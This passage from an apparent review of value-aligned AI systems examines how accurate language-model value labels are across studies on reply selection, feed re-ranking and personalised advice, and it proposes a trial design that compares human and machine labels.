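The trial cannot separate label error from other sources of error. The system gets a person's first choice wrong more than half the time. When it does, the network may have mislabelled the action, the person's rating may be too rough, the preference term may have reversed the order, or the person may have chosen for a reason outside the six values.

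### Choosing the reply closest to a target

*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that chooses between replies to a question. A language model labels each reply with scores from 0 to 1 on several attributes, and the system picks the reply whose scores are closest to a target profile, measured by straight-line distance. The experiment changed only the source of the labels and kept the profile and the selection rule fixed.

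For moral attributes, Adams and colleagues used questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit with replies from chatbots. Three crowdworkers had linked each reply to a rule about right and wrong, marked whether the reply agreed with the rule, and chosen which of six moral concerns the rule involved: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. The researchers turned each worker's answers into −1, 0 or +1 for each concern, added up the three workers' numbers and rescaled the sum to run from 0 to 1. A reply gets 0.5 for a concern if the concern is irrelevant, but also if one worker's +1 cancels another's −1.

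The correct choice is the reply whose human labels are closest to the target. The system applies the same target and distance rule to the machine's labels, so a wrong choice can come only from a difference between the human and machine labels.

The machine labels led to the correct choice in 58.9% of cases with Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and in 58.1% with a 3-billion-parameter model. Guessing between two replies would be correct half the time. Replacing human labels with machine labels changed the choice in about four cases out of ten.

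This may be less bad for machine labels than it sounds. The human labels are rough, since they rest on three workers' answers, and the targets were random combinations of attribute values. Two replies can be almost equally far from such a target, and then a tiny difference in the labels decides between them. Adams and colleagues left out exact ties but gave near ties full weight. Recording how much farther the wrong reply was from the target would show how many of the mistakes mattered.

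The type of label also seems to matter. On a second dataset, with human ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, accuracy rose from 59.0% with the small model to 68.4% with the large one. For the moral labels, the large model was barely more accurate than the small one. The moral judgements may be harder for both models, or the crowdworkers' labels may be too noisy for a better model to match them more closely.

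Adams and colleagues ran the same test with Kaleido, the model trained on GPT-4's value labels. It did only slightly better than guessing, even though raters had approved about 92% of its valences. One reason may be that they converted its output to 1 point for "supports", 0.5 for "either" and 0 for "opposes", without using its relevance score. If Kaleido outputs "supports" or "opposes" for a concern unrelated to the reply, that score affects the choice, while the human label stays at 0.5.

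The results also support scoring the attributes first instead of asking a model to choose. When the small model received a description of the target and picked a reply directly, it was right in 55.1% of cases on the moral dataset, three percentage points less than with separate scores. It was particularly inaccurate when the target was low on every attribute, because it tended to pick replies that were high on them. With separate scores and a fixed rule, accuracy was similar for high and low targets. This would matter for people whose priorities differ from the model's usual choices.

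With the language model Mistral 7B, scoring all the replies in one prompt instead of separately raised accuracy over all possible moral targets slightly, from 54.6% to 55.8%. Adding five labelled examples raised it to 56.2%.

The distance rule treats the numbers in a profile as targets, not as importance weights. With a target of 0.5 for care, a reply that scores 0.5 is better than one that scores 1, although the second supports care more. In a weighted sum, any positive weight for care would favour the second reply. A person who cares little about loyalty would have a low weight for it, but a low target would mean that she prefers disloyal replies. The test shows that label differences can change many choices under a distance rule with invented profiles, but not how often they change a weighted ranking for real people.

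### Recognising a re-ranked feed

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ranked posts rather than actions, using real people's values. Their system labels posts with the GPT-4o prompt that came closer to the average human rating than a single rater did. The user gives each Schwartz value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranks the posts by the weighted sum of their labels. Posts with the same score keep their order from the platform's feed.

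A score for a post means something different from a score for an action. Someone who wants to read more about achievement may not want to take the most ambitious option herself, and a post about a brave rescue isn't advice on whether to attempt one. The labels also record only support, so giving tradition a weight of 1 doesn't move posts that mock it below neutral ones.

In the first experiment, 141 people completed the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire. Each then made four comparisons between two feeds of 20 posts from their own X account. One feed showed the posts in the platform's order, and the other ranked them by a single value important to the person. Participants had to say which feed had more content reflecting that value.

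People identified the feed correctly in 76.1% of cases. If everyone who couldn't tell the difference guessed, and half of those guesses were right, people actually recognised the feed in about 52% of cases. Accuracy by value was 89.7% for caring, 62.0% for self-directed action and 47.1% for interpersonal conformity, though the last figure is based on only 17 comparisons.

This experiment comes fairly close to testing the labels alone. One value had a weight of 1 and the rest had 0, so the result could not be affected by errors in weighing values against each other. The questionnaire only determined which values to test, and the question named the value, so an inaccurate profile could not make the answer wrong. But participants may have failed to recognise a feed even when the labels were good, because they understood the value differently, the available posts said little about it, or the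 platform's feed was already full of it. For example, feeds ranked by stimulation and hedonism were relatively hard to recognise, and these were the two strongest values in the platform's own feeds.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They could change one to five sliders or all 19, depending on their group. They then picked out the feed that followed their weights in 63.4% of cases. Those who had changed one slider were right 72.6% of the time, and those who had changed more were right 61.5%. After correcting for guessing, these figures are about 45% and 23%. The comparison between one slider and several was exploratory, and accuracy didn't keep falling as people changed more sliders. Label errors, conflicts between the chosen values and the difficulty of keeping several values in mind could all have contributed, and the experiment can't separate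 their effects.

Most of the 47 people who could change all 19 sliders set weights that were only loosely related to their questionnaire scores, with an average correlation of 0.39. Some of the difference is reasonable, since what people want to read differs from what guides their lives. But a system that took someone's weights from the questionnaire could still give her the wrong feed, even with perfect labels.

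Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the order of posts in the value-ranked feeds and in the platform's feeds (0.06 on average). They conclude that the platform's ranking does not reflect the values users want to see. The correlation alone is weak evidence that the value-based ranking reflects those values, because a random order would also have a correlation of about 0 with the platform's order.

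A feed also tests labels less strictly than a ranking of actions does. People can recognise a feed about caring even if several of its 20 posts are unrelated, but one wrong label may be enough to put a bad action first in a ranking. Neither experiment asked participants which feed they preferred.

### Selecting values for advice

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, by Poole and Jahanbakhsh, uses value labels to decide what a chatbot should emphasise in its advice. A language model labels each of the 19 Schwartz values as irrelevant (0), partly relevant (0.5) or central (1) to the user's question. The system multiplies each label by the user's centred questionnaire score for that value and selects the two values with the highest products. It then prompts the chatbot to give advice in line with these two values, and to give lower priority to up to two relevant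 values that the user rates below her own average.

Suppose a question involves achievement, caring and tradition, and a person's centred scores for them are 1.2, 0.8 and 0.7. If the relevance labels are 0.5 for achievement and 1 for the other two, multiplying each score by its label gives 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. The system selects the two values with the highest products, caring and tradition, and leaves out achievement, the value she cares about most. If the label for achievement were 1, its product would be 1.2 and it would replace tradition. A wrong relevance label changes the selection only if it moves a value into or out of the top two, and any value outside the top two is left out of the prompt.

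Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested the method with 152 real profiles on invented requests for advice, each built around a conflict between two values. They had a second language model rate how strongly each piece of advice expressed the relevant values, then correlated these ratings with the person's profile. The correlation was 0.131 without personalisation, 0.292 when the prompt contained the whole profile, and 0.372 when it contained only the selected values. Combining this last prompt with further training gave a correlation of 0.522.

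The gain over the full profile seems to depend largely on telling the chatbot which relevant values the person cares less about. In a separate test on half as many responses, removing that part of the prompt lowered the correlation from 0.363 to 0.295, about what the full profile had achieved in the main test. Telling the chatbot only which two values matter most may therefore be no better than giving it the whole profile.

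People's own ratings showed a much smaller change. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had 51 people rate, from 1 to 6, how strongly pieces of advice emphasised particular values. Ratings for the selected values averaged 4.62 in the personalised advice and 4.44 in the ordinary advice. The human and machine ratings correlated at 0.48, so one accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. The automatic rating is good enough to compare methods over thousands of responses, but much less reliable for a single response.

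The participants also gave average ratings of about 3.2 to values that the labeller had marked as irrelevant. On the scale in the machine rater's instructions, 3 means "a little like this concept". Some people may have avoided the lowest answers, or the labeller may have missed values that people could see. A missed value gets a product of 0 however much the person cares about it. The main test would not detect this error, because it left values labelled irrelevant out of both the prompt and the score.

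The advice matched people's profiles least well when they put self-enhancement values such as power, achievement and wealth first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that language models tend to give cautious, considerate advice and are harder to steer towards values that conflict with this tendency. Their results are consistent with that explanation, but the machine rater might also be worse at detecting self-enhancement values. A system for ranking actions could avoid the steering problem by applying a person's weights arithmetically instead of prompting a model to give advice that reflects them, but it would still depend on fair labels for ambitious actions.

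The study does not separate label error from error in the profile, the chatbot's response or the automatic rating. It also measures a different kind of success from *ValuePilot*. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they are not trying to predict what users choose, and no participant ranked a set of options. Repeating the test with relevance labels from people would show how much the labeller's mistakes affect the advice.

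### Swapping the labels

The *ValuePilot* trial used real people's rankings, and *Steerable Pluralism* swapped human and machine labels, but no study described here did both. In a trial that did, people would first state their value profiles and rank their own options. A second group would label each action for each value on the same −1 to +1 scale as the machine, without seeing the machine's labels. The system would then rank each person's options once with the machine labels and once with the average human labels, keeping the profile and the rule the same.

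Suppose a system's first choice is correct in 46% of cases with machine labels and 60% with human labels. Using machine labels then lowers accuracy by 14 percentage points. If the system also scores 46% with human labels, closer agreement with human consensus would not improve its first choices, and the designers should look at the profile, the rule or the list of values.

To compare the two sets of labels fairly, the designers should choose the rule's setting separately for each set, using people who are not in the final test. A setting such as *ValuePilot*'s 0.3 may partly compensate for biases in the network's labels. If the designers keep it when they switch to human labels, the human labels may perform badly for that reason alone.

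A third ranking could use each person's own labels, to test whether these work better than a common set. However, someone who has just ranked an action first may justify that choice by labelling it favourably on every value. To reduce this bias, the researchers could collect the labels and the rankings some weeks apart, with half of the participants labelling first. Even then, people's tendency to project their own values could make personal labels look more accurate than they are.

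Researchers can use the same answers to test the other parts of the system. To test the profile, they could estimate a person's weights from her rankings in half of the scenarios and use them to predict her rankings in the other half. To test the rule, they could replace it with a plain weighted sum. Two sets of labels, two profiles and two rules give eight rankings for every decision, and calculating them takes no extra time from the participants. Comparing all eight would also reveal combined effects, for instance if better labels help only when the weights are accurate.

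People don't always rank the same options in the same way, so a system can't realistically be expected to agree with them perfectly. Asking them to repeat some of the rankings a few weeks later would give a practical upper limit on agreement. If people repeat their own first choice in 70% of cases, a system that matches it in 60% is doing well.

A trial of *ValuePilot*'s size, with 40 people and 11 scenarios, would give 440 first choices and could detect a fairly large effect. If exactly one of the two rankings is right in 20% of these cases, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. A five-point gap would then probably not be due to chance, but a two-point gap could be. The real uncertainty would be larger because each person answers several questions and everyone sees the same scenarios, so more people and scenarios would be better.

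The team could run a partial test with the existing answers. Participants ticked the values each action represented, and the average ticks could serve as human labels. The ticks do not record direction or strength, so for a fair comparison the team would first have to reduce the network's scores to the same yes-or-no format. The test would show whether people and the network identify the same values, and whether their differences change the rankings. To test the effect of scores with the wrong sign, the team would need people to label the actions again.
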